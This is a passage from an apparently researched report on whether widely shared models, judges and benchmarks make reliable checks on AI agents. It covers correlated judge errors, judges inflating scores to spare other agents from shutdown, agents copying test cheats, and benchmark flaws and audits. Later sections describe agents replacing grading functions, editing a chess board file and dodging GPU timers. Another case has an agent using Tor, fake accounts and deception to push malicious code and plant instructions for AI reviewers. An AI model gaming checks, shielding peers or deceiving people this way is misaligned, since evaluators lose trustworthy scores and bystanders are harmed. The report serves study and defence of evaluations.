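| Stanford's Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

A common maker explained only part of this. On Helm, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer 2.2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. Accuracy had a much larger effect. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average shared wrong answers 13.5 points more often than two average models. On the Hugging Face data, a common architecture had the largest effect, at 7.6 points, followed by a common company at 6.6 and accuracy at 5.0. Changing supplier therefore makes errors somewhat more independent, but apparently less so when both suppliers' models are accurate.

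A product's name can also be a poor guide to what is inside it. On questions that both got wrong, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A factory that bought its main counter from one such company and its backup from the other would believe it had two independent counts, even though both could contain the same errors.

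Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants independently at random, 0.75^20 of them, or about 0.3%, would get no interview. When each firm picked a language model at random to do the ranking, about 20% got none, the same share as with between five and six independent firms. Some of this agreement is legitimate, because some applicants are a poor fit for the job, and some firms will have picked the same model. But the result suggests that the number of users can far overstate the number of separate judgements, which is what matters for the argument that one of twenty other customers would notice a fault.

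Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, put similarity on a single scale. Their measure compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their errors were unrelated:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models each get 80% of four-option questions right, by chance they would both be right on 64% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. If they agree on 80% instead, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. Unrelated errors would give a similarity of zero. The full measure also accounts for each model's confidence in each option.

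Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it. The link remained after they controlled for each model's actual accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B 67% correct, but their actual scores on a multiple-choice version were 41% and 51%.

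A judge can overrate similar models without any loyalty to them, because it shares their wrong answers and so marks them correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason, and underrated more accurate ones by marking their correct answers wrong.

Both studies found that errors become more alike as models improve. According to work by Song cited in *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a reviewer based on a different model can catch errors that a reviewer based on the same model misses, but the reviewer's ability matters as much as its independence. This makes it hard for a developer to choose a reviewer, because the most capable one available may also share most of the agent's blind spots. The models in the two 2025 studies are now old and their mistakes were unintentional, so the exact percentages won't carry over to current systems or to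 agents that deliberately look for shared errors.

### Whether AI checkers are lenient

An AI agent acting as a judge might also recognise bad work and pass it anyway. In routine grading, the evidence from 2026 shows little favouritism. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as a judge. GPT-5.4 gave OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 a score of 52.6%, while judges from two other companies gave it 51.2% and 55.2%. None of the three judges in *SecRespond* noticeably favoured models from its own family.

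Judges differ much more in how strict they are. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three AI agents reviewed 117 papers they had written. The average scores from the strictest and most lenient reviewers were 2.8 points apart, but the most lenient one was lenient with all three agents' papers and didn't give its own its highest marks. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared a panel of judges from outside companies with a judge from the same family as the agent. In 48 of 192 comparisons, the panel preferred the agent and the related judge did not, while the reverse happened four times. On another test, the related judge favored the agent more, preferring its repaired answers in 30 of 35 cases, compared with 25 for the panel.

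These results seem to conflict with those of Goel and colleagues, whose judges consistently favoured similar models. One likely reason is that their judges had to rely on their own knowledge, whereas the judges in *SecRespond* worked from a detailed marking scheme, which, if it is good, leaves less room for a judge's mistaken beliefs.

Labels and context still affect scores somewhat. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) found that scores changed measurably when models assessed themselves or could see who had written an answer. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, puts that model's bias towards work labelled as Claude's at under 0.2 points on a 10-point scale and reports a larger bias in the older Haiku 4.5.

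Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to check computer code and the use of software tools. The models missed risky or incorrect actions more often when the action appeared in their own earlier turn than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. Telling a model that it had produced the action didn't have this effect by itself. A developer can remove this bias by starting a new conversation for each check, without buying a different model.

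A model may grade another agent less accurately when a low score would harm that agent. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave a model a routine task involving another AI agent, along with context showing that the two had interacted before. The researchers did not tell the model to protect the other agent or offer it any incentive to do so. Models sometimes inflated the other agent's scores to keep it above the shutdown threshold.

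*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports some form of protective behaviour in all eight models tested, from developers in the United States and China. In an interview about the work, Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) adds that some models pretended to grade accurately when they thought people were monitoring them and adjusted the scores when they thought nobody was. Others objected openly. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication, notes that Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 in particular sometimes refused the task because they considered the shutdown unethical. When a model openly refuses, the operator at least knows that there is no valid score.

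The researchers designed these scenarios to bring out such behaviour, so the results don't show how often a deployed judge would inflate a score. But they weaken the assumption that a checker with nothing to gain will be neutral. Much of the theory about collusion concerns bargains between AI systems, and these scenarios involved no bargain. For the factory, a judge that sees only pictures of the belt would be safer than one that also reads about the agent's history and the consequences of a low count.

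### When other users copy the cheat

The case for shared components depends partly on other users noticing a fault and complaining. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, which show what can happen when the other users are agents with the same incentive.

Each agent got a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so an agent could pass them all only by writing code to fit the error. The instructions forbade this and told agents to stop and report any problem they couldn't solve honestly. In the team experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether the automatic check had accepted it.

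Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Of its agents, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams, 4% cheated when the record contained only honest work, and 94% cheated when it contained a cheat that the check had accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception among the models Vaid tested. When its agents could see an accepted cheat, all 84 reported the faulty test.

In teams with an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, with no example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence explaining that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the 68 single agents that read the sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 team agents that had an empty record and didn't read it.

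Catching cheats only partly stopped other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer that read the code approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the rejected code also cheated. When agents saw a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission. The results also fit another explanation, that even a rejected cheat shows other agents how to pass the test.

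Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Over the next rounds, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30%. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Early warnings reduced cheating. With one cheater in the record and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the check had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the same cheat carried no label.

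The tests made cheating unusually tempting because no honest solution could pass. The cheating also didn't always continue on a second problem. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second problem.

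Who else uses the vision module therefore matters more than how many others do. The twenty other firms want correct counts, and their staff might complain if the module counts some screws twice. But if those firms also have agents that earn points for a high count, the agents have a reason to exploit the flaw and not report it.

### One flaw and one repair for every user

Suppose all twenty-one firms do have such agents. If they share one module, any agent may find a flaw and the others can copy the exploit, but the maker can then repair the module for everybody. If each firm uses a different module, a flaw affects only one firm, but each maker has to find the flaws in its own module.

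This example uses invented numbers to compare these effects. In it, each agent has a 2% chance per week of finding a flaw, and each affected firm independently has a 5% chance per week of noticing its false counts. A discovery spreads immediately among agents that face the same module, and agents look for a new flaw after each repair.

| | One shared module | Twenty-one separate modules |
|---|---|---|
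| Average wait until an agent finds a flaw | 2.9 weeks | 50 weeks |
| Average wait until a firm notices | 1.5 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Share of time with false counts, if repairs are immediate | 34% | 29% |
| Share of time with false counts, if repairs take four weeks | 66% | 32% |

When repairs are immediate, sharing makes little difference because it speeds up discovery and detection by similar amounts. Slow repairs hurt the shared module far more, because agents find a new flaw so soon after each repair that the firms spend nearly half their time waiting for updates. A firm that never installs the update on its local copy is still exposed to the faster discovery of flaws but doesn't benefit from the faster detection.

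If flaws eventually run out, however, sharing is much better over the long run. Suppose each module has ten flaws. With immediate repairs, the shared module causes about 320 firm-weeks of false counts before the last flaw is gone (10 flaws × 21 firms × 1.5 weeks). The separate modules cause 4,200, because each firm has to go through its own ten flaws at 20 weeks each. This assumes that each repair removes a flaw and doesn't just send the agents to a neighbouring one.

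Zhao and colleagues' repair of their judge is encouraging. They took 20,000 answers written by another model, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The repaired judges accepted almost none of the ten empty answers on any of the five question sets, although none of the ten had appeared in the added examples. The smaller judge still agreed closely with human graders, scoring 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. One round of retraining dealt with a whole family of flaws, and anyone who adopts the new judge benefits.

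That test used a fixed list of empty answers. The detector in Uesato and colleagues' block world also performed very well until an agent trained against it. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether misleading phrases would work at the end of an answer in cases where they no longer work at the beginning.

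## Audits of graders and test suites that many developers share

Rival developers test their coding agents on the same public benchmarks, each of which combines a set of tasks with a program that scores the attempts. SWE-bench, one of the most widely used, takes bug reports from open-source Python projects and scores an agent's patch (its change to the code) by running the tests that came with the original human fix. The benchmark's creators gain nothing from any one agent's score, but the developer who downloads a copy and runs it benefits from a high score.

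If wide use keeps a shared component reliable, popular benchmarks should have few flaws. The benchmarks' builders, not agents altering the common source, introduced the flaws described below. These flaws are therefore evidence of how well users notice ordinary faults, but they provide little evidence about sabotage.

### A fault in most of the benchmarks

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, describe BenchJack, a coding agent that audits benchmarks. It works in three stages:

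1. It maps how the benchmark runs and scores an attempt, and where the grader handles anything an agent can influence.
2. It searches for flaws, using a list of eight types that the researchers drew up from past incidents.
3. It writes an attack that aims for the highest possible score without solving any tasks, then keeps improving it.

The attack has to go through the benchmark's official procedure and use only the information and actions available to a model under test.

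BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws in ten popular benchmarks of programming, web browsing, computer use and similar work. On nine of them, its attacks got a near-perfect score without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, which mixes several kinds of task, the attack worked on every task of one kind.

In six of the ten benchmarks, the main flaw was that the grader shared an environment with the agent, relied on output the agent could influence, or both. The factory's reward calculation would have the same flaw if it read the count from a file in the agent's folder.

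Wang and colleagues then had another coding agent repair the benchmarks. The original attacks almost stopped working, but when BenchJack attacked again, only four repairs had cut the share of vulnerable tasks by more than half. Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable, as did SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that software engineers had checked. A small code change doesn't separate an agent from a grader that runs in the same process.

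After three rounds of attack and repair, fewer than 10% of the other four benchmarks' tasks were still vulnerable, and BenchJack could find no working attack on two of them. All ten benchmarks had outside authors and many users. Developers could repair the ones that already kept the agent well away from the grader.

### How often agents cheat

Agents may seldom try an attack that works in an audit. Hamin and Edelman, of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, looked for cheating in CAISI's own evaluation records. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how evaluators built it, in a way that invalidates the measurement. CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* adds that only the evaluator's intent matters, so an agent can cheat without breaking a stated rule or realising it has done anything wrong.

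CAISI distinguishes two kinds of cheating. Solution contamination is when the agent finds an answer it shouldn't have had access to, and grader gaming is when it exploits a weakness in the scoring. AI reviewers searched the records for both, and people checked every successful case that CAISI reported.

| Benchmark | What agents did | Share of records in which cheating succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found the answers online | 0.3% |
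| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code that only suited the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version (known security flaws) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

These figures are lower bounds, because the reviewers may have missed some cases. CAISI found that failed attempts were much more common. For example, all five models it tested on SWE-bench Verified edited the tests at least once, but the edits had no effect because the scoring program restores the tests before running them.

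The records also come from older models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports far more cheating by a recent model on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type with 731 public tasks. The unnamed model copied published solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of them, so about a third of those passes had depended on access to the answers. Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 5% of its runs.

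Dan and colleagues now cut off the internet while the agent works, then apply its patch to a fresh copy of the task before grading. The fresh copy was necessary because, in a few runs, agents that couldn't download a software package made a fake one outside their patch. Their work passed in their own workspace but failed in the fresh copy.

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that had this separation from the start. Experts recruited through the company Mercor wrote its 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. A separate verifier scores the work with its own clean code, partly on hidden cases. Before accepting a task, the team told agents to get a high score without doing the engineering. Some of these agents could read the verifier's source code.

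Fourteen models then made a total of 2,912 runs at the tasks. The team found cheating or attempted cheating in 38 runs (1.3%), and no attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. Eight of the 38 runs scored above zero, and Cole and colleagues changed those scores to zero. Keeping the original scores would not have changed the ranking.

Mercor's researchers audited their own benchmark, so they had an interest in finding few problems, but they released the records of the agents' work for others to check. The good result came from isolation and from attacks before release. It can't have come from wide use, because the benchmark was new.

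Even with isolation, the visible test cases were not a good guide to quality. On the 21 tasks that allowed a comparison, agents scored an average of 18 points higher on the visible cases than on the hidden ones. Some of the difference came from shortcuts. In one task, Gemini 4 Argon wrote special fast paths for functions that appeared in the visible examples, and those paths failed the hidden checks. A developer who graded agents only on the visible cases would have missed these failures.

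### Errors that cost developers points

Developers who use a shared test have more reason to complain when it rejects good work, which lowers their scores, than when it accepts bad work, which raises them.

In 2024, OpenAI had experts review 1,699 problems from SWE-bench, with three experts reviewing each one, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for this decision.

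Many tests reject correct work. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each problem. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name that wasn't in the problem description. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

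The second reason is that the models' training data included the answers. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and all three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. Sharing contributed directly to this flaw, because developers train models on public code and discussions of it.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Five months later it audited that benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*).

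The February audit could reveal little about tests that are too lenient, because OpenAI had selected problems that a model kept failing. The BenchJack paper wrongly describes the flawed tests as ones that incorrect solutions could pass. The later audit did look for lenient tests, and its human reviewers chose poor test coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks.

The repair of SWE-Bench Pro shows the same imbalance. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing suspected faults. The total makes the benchmark sound worse than it was, since nearly half of these tasks needed changes only to their grading files. Still, the categories are informative:

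| Main defect | Tasks repaired or removed |
|---|---|
| Could make correct solutions fail | 403 |
| Gave away the solution or tested too little | 56 |
| Other | 21 |

The engineers removed almost all the tasks they found whose tests checked too little, and wrote no new tests for the few they kept. They seem to have missed many others. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 of the 642 tasks in the repaired benchmark. On 23 of them, it produced a wrong patch that passed the tests. One patch was supposed to rewrite database queries in general, but it looked up the answers for the 16 queries in the tests.

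Rajan counted such a patch as wrong only if it failed an additional test that the original human fix passed. AI models judged which behaviour was wrong, with no human review, so the 23% is less certain than a count of crashes would be. But it is well above the share that reviewers had found by reading the tasks, and it comes from one round of attacks with a mid-range model.

A stronger model also finds more faults in the same tests. On 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 found passing patches that behaved differently from the human fix on 22.4% of the tasks, and Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%. Some of these patches may be legitimate alternatives. The figures fall to 8.2% and 21.8% if only differences on cases described in the bug report count. A grader's good record with older agents is therefore limited evidence that it will work with newer ones.

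### When the tests provide the reward

Lenient tests do more harm when an agent trains on them, because they can reinforce wrong behaviour. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company turns about 236,000 changes that programmers made to public projects into 30,000–60,000 training tasks. Each project's own tests determine the main reward, which is 1 if the agent's patch passes and 0 if it fails.

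Poolside keeps a task only if the original human change passes the tests and an empty change fails them. Dan and colleagues ran the same two checks on their repaired benchmark, and every task passed both. The checks remove tests that are broken or test nothing, but they don't catch tests that accept a plausible wrong answer. The 23 tasks that Rajan's attacker beat had all passed both checks.

Public training data contains wrong answers that earned a reward. Rajan examined 5,016 records of coding attempts that researchers had used to train the model SWE-agent-LM-32B, each kept because its patch passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 patches that differed from the reference fix, and 19.4% behaved differently from it on a case that the bug report described. Many of these differences were harmless, such as returning results in a different order. An AI review judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes,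 including one that removed security checks from a login system.

The rate was 5.4% in a second public training set and 2.3% in a third, from NVIDIA. It is less clear how much such errors harm the trained model. Rajan makes no claim about this, but cites a preregistered experiment in which leaky tests changed performance on new problems by only 0.2 percentage points. That suggests little harm to coding skill, but the experiment didn't measure whether a model has learned to look for weak tests.

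Models can learn that habit more directly from leaks. The SWE-bench environments included each project's version history, and the builders had failed to delete later changes from it, including the correct fix. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training a language model, Qwen3-32B, in the unrepaired environments. The model tended to earn rewards by looking up these later changes. Programmers normally consult version history, so a model could start doing this without intending to cheat.

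Poolside found that all four benchmarks it used to evaluate its coding agents were open to cheating to some degree, through leaked history or web searches for solutions. It removed the leaked history from its own copies, reported the problem to the maintainers and sent them fixes. It also searched its own agents' records and found no significant cheating. Users should behave this way if the argument for shared components is right. Poolside had some incentive to do so, since a leak that helped its rivals cheat would make its own honest scores look worse.

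Repairs to test suites also need checking. When Rajan had a model write new tests for weak tasks, 61.9% of the tests with a clear result rejected the correct solution. An AI judge rated seven of eight tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. The first version of Rajan's paper relied on the judge and reported far more success, which the second version corrected. By the third version, Rajan had confirmed 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-agent-LM data and produced working tests against 290 of them.

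### Who pays for a weak grader

AI laboratories also buy training environments, which package tasks with the software and graders that agents need to practise on them. *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, by Barber and Denain in a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, cites a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment companies and AI laboratories. Reward hacking was a leading concern, and sellers found it hard to maintain quality as they hired more people to build tasks.

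The buyer bears most of the loss from a weak environment. Wright (2026), in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, warns sellers that broken software around a task makes the buyer's model worse. Wright, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, has also written about other complaints from laboratories, including that sellers don't read the records of what agents did and don't employ subject experts. Both omissions save sellers money on checks that would reveal a grader's faults.

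A rough calculation shows when a seller would skip such checks. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 404 hours of review for SWE-Bench Pro V2 would cost about $55 for each of the 731 original tasks. Suppose a seller charges $500 per task and refunds the price of any task that the buyer finds to be broken. If 30% are broken, and the buyer detects a share q of those, the expected refund per task is

0.30 × q × $500 = $150q.

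The seller saves money by skipping a review unless q is above about 37%, even if the review would catch every fault. The price and refund terms are invented, and a seller who wants repeat business has more to lose than a refund. But the calculation suggests that a buyer's own inspections matter more than the seller's neutrality towards the agent's score, because a neutral seller can still deliver a poor grader to save the cost of checking it.

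Audits can be cheap. Rajan's audit of the NVIDIA data cost $2.51 for 384 attempts. It was possible because the data was public and included reference solutions. A laboratory can run similar checks on private environments it has bought, but outside researchers can't.

A laboratory's incentives depend on how it uses the grader. Training with a lenient grader can damage the laboratory's product, so it has good reason to look for faults. In a published comparison, though, leniency makes the product look better. When several laboratories buy the same environment, one that reports a fault also improves the environment for its rivals, so it may prefer to fix the fault privately.

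### How long the flaws lasted

The main advantage of sharing should be that outsiders can find flaws, and they found serious ones in the public benchmarks, some of them quickly. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) appeared two months after SWE-bench Verified and reported that 37 of the benchmark's 500 problems had a direct solution in the bug report or the discussion. It also classed 55% of the passes by one GPT-4-based agent as suspicious. Excluding those passes lowered the agent's score from 22.4% to 10.0%.

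Developers continued to use the benchmark anyway.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | OpenAI publishes SWE-bench Verified |
| October 2024 | *SWE-Bench+* reports leaked solutions and weak tests |
| 2025 | Users discover that agents can find later fixes in the version history |
| February 2026 | OpenAI stops reporting scores and recommends SWE-Bench Pro |
| July 2026 | OpenAI withdraws the recommendation |
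| October 2026 | Dan and colleagues release a repaired SWE-Bench Pro |
| November 2026 | Rajan reports wrong patches that pass 23 of 100 sampled tasks in the repaired version |

Sixteen months passed between the first report of leaked solutions and OpenAI's decision to abandon SWE-bench Verified. Developers had meanwhile made the benchmark a standard part of their announcements of new models, and Rajan collected results from 134 public submissions. The faults affected comparisons across the industry, whereas a fault in a private test suite would have distorted only one developer's decisions. In the earlier calculation with twenty-one firms, a shared module did so much worse than separate ones because repairs were slow.

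Repairs also have to reach each user's local copy. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, and only learned that other evaluators ran it without access by reading their published records. The benchmark's documentation didn't specify which setting was correct. A new release may also leave known types of fault in place. Rajan found four wrong answers that had passed Terminal-Bench 2. The next version fixed many other problems but would still have accepted all four.

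CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends that benchmark builders specify what agents may use, including whether they may use the internet. It also advises evaluators to close loopholes, state the rules clearly, keep some tests hidden, and use AI tools and human checks to review records of the agents' work. CAISI now runs its own coding evaluations offline.

Publishing those records, as it advises, makes better use of having many users. SWE-bench hosts the records behind its leaderboard submissions, so when users discovered the leak in the version history, they could see which past results it had affected. The factory could likewise keep the camera's pictures. If another firm later found a fault in the vision module, the factory could run the repaired version on the old pictures and correct its past counts, as long as the pictures showed the real belt.

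## Case reports of agents tampering with components they relied on

The faults in SWE-bench and similar benchmarks existed before any agent exploited them. In other cases, agents have interfered with the software that judged them, or tried to change software that other people share. Most of the reports come from people who discovered the interference while measuring something else, such as programming or hacking skill.

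### Grading code changed while it ran

METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, describes its tests of programming and AI research skills in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one test, the scoring code compared the agent's answer with the correct one using PyTorch, a free library for calculations on large arrays of numbers. OpenAI's o3 submitted an object with its own rule for equality, which made it equal to everything, so the comparison always succeeded. Much of the AI industry depends on PyTorch, but o3 got round it without affecting any other users.

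METR describes this as overwriting PyTorch's equality operator. However, PyTorch lets programmers define objects with their own rules, which has legitimate uses, so the library was working as intended and its other users had nothing to report.

In a task based on programming contests, o3 replaced the grading function in memory with one that reported success for every program. Its first replacement failed because the scoring code required a different kind of function, so o3 worked out the problem and wrote another.

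METR, an independent party, wrote and ran the scoring code and wanted an accurate score. It had also tried the tasks on people and AI agents beforehand to make cheating harder. But code that o3 wrote could still access the scoring code.

o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, one of METR's sets of tasks. On another set, RE-Bench, it cheated more than 43 times as often, or in about 30% of runs, and on one RE-Bench task it cheated every time. The RE-Bench tasks may simply be harder. But METR also points out that they let the agent read the whole scoring function, which makes the function easier to get around and may give the agent the idea. Publishing a component's code lets outsiders look for flaws in it, but it gives the agent the same opportunity.

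METR noticed the cheating on RE-Bench because some scores were implausibly high. It then read every run on the affected tasks and found many failed attempts to cheat as well. HCAST scores can't exceed 1, so METR had another AI model search the records of the HCAST runs, and people checked what it flagged.

o3 could often recognise that METR didn't want this behaviour. METR asked it ten times whether one of its cheating plans matched the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On another task, instructions not to cheat had almost no effect. o3 also cheated in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences. METR pays people who attempt the same tasks according to their scores, but it knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people have easier ways to cheat, such as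 starting the clock late.

An agent can also tamper with the record a component analyses without changing the component itself. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) gives revised figures for a chess experiment that Bondarenko and colleagues ran at Palisade Research in 2025. They told models to win against Stockfish, a popular free chess engine. o3 edited the file that stored the board. It hacked the game in 88% of its runs and never won fairly, while the older o1-preview attempted hacks in 36% of 123 runs. Stockfish could still analyse any position it received, but the file no longer recorded the game actually played. The models had no fair way to win, so the 88% figure is a poor guide to how o3 would behave on a task it could do.

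### Timers that kept accurate time

It is easy to falsify timings on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculations. The main processor sends work to the GPU and carries on without waiting for the result, so a grader has to wait for the GPU to finish before stopping the clock. If a calculation takes 10 milliseconds and sending it to the GPU takes 0.05 milliseconds, a grader that doesn't wait will record 0.05 milliseconds, an apparent 200-fold speed-up, even though its clock is accurate.

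METR caught o3 tampering with the grader when asked to write a fast GPU program. o3 disabled the step that makes the grader wait for the GPU to finish. It also searched the running scoring code for the correct answer, which the grader had already calculated, and returned that. The answer was right and seemed to have taken almost no time.

In 2025, similar problems arose in two systems designed to write fast GPU code, both of which used tasks from KernelBench, a public benchmark from Stanford University. The Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer could make some operations up to 100 times faster. Within days, a user who tried the published code reported a threefold slowdown. Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a memory-handling flaw in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the check for correct results.

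The other system, CUDA-L1, used reinforcement learning to train a model, with measured speed as the reward. Some of the model's programs moved work onto extra streams, which are separate queues of work on the GPU, while the timer measured only the main stream. The developers found this trick in 82 of 250 programs, and it had raised the average apparent speed-up to about 18-fold. The false readings also raised the model's reward during training. Whether this was tampering or gaming is debatable, since the programs did not alter the timer but ran work that it did not measure.

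Outsiders caught Sakana's mistake because the company had published its programs. This is good evidence that openness helps expose such mistakes, but only indirect evidence that shared use does, because the outsiders were checking a surprising claim and didn't need to rely on the same grader for their own work.

An agent can also get a misleading time without hiding any work. *Reward Hacking* summarises a case from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April 2026 report on the model's tests. The model measured the same code repeatedly in the hope of a good reading, and its notes included the line "Try 8 more runs to get a lucky low". If readings vary at random with a standard deviation of 5%, the best of eight will on average make the code look about 7% faster than it is. A grader can prevent this by timing the final version itself in a fresh run.

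In another evaluation, Mythos Preview moved its calculation into a function that ran outside the timed section, so the timer measured only a lookup. A related model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, still did something similar in November 2026. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a run on a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task in which the model did an unusual amount of work outside the function that the grader measured.

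### A malicious change to a shared project

In all the cases above, the agent interfered only with its own evaluation, but in July 2026 an agent tried to change shared software at its source. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing whether AI models could break into simulated computer networks and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous hacking.

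According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that the target system got its software from GitHub, and looked for related projects. The one it chose belonged to a real developer who had nothing to do with the test. The agent then took these steps:

1. It created a GitHub account through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, to evade the site's sign-up checks.
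2. It proposed a change to the project that contained malicious code.
3. It used several fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the change.
4. When reviewers objected, it called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it, and tried to add the malicious code again.

The maintainer never approved the change. The agent kept trying until it reached the limit on how much text it could process in one run.

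The agent was after the protected data, so this was not reward tampering, and the project was not part of the measurement chain that would score its attempt. But an agent that wanted to corrupt the factory's vision module at its source could take the same steps with the module's maker. The incident shows that a 2026 model will attempt two of the five routes in the factory example, altering a common source and influencing the people who maintain it, though it doesn't show that either would work.

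The incident is also the best example so far of outsiders protecting a shared component. A member of the public suspected the code, opened it in a secure environment and warned that it was malicious. AISI staff found out when their security monitoring flagged the Tor traffic on 28 July, up to three days after the unsanctioned actions began. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

The people who stopped the attack were reviewing a proposed change before release. The argument from shared use usually relies instead on customers noticing a fault after an update has reached them. Review before release helps even if a project has few users, as long as somebody reads the changes carefully. UK AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

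Maintainers who rely on AI to review code may be easier to fool. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic examined the records of eight other Mythos 5 runs. In five of them, the agent expected an AI system to review its code and tried to plant instructions to steer the review.

There were too few runs to estimate rates precisely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in a total of 44 runs, which is compatible with a combined rate of up to about 7%.

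That calculation treats the runs as independent, but some weren't. One agent left public messages on GitHub inviting other agents working on the same challenge to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them.

UK AISI's test also made misbehaviour more likely. In some runs, the instructions mistakenly prohibited access to a network the agent needed, and Mythos 5 tried to attack that network in seven of ten such runs. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people on the internet. But AISI notes that some agents took unsanctioned actions even when their instructions allowed the intended solution.

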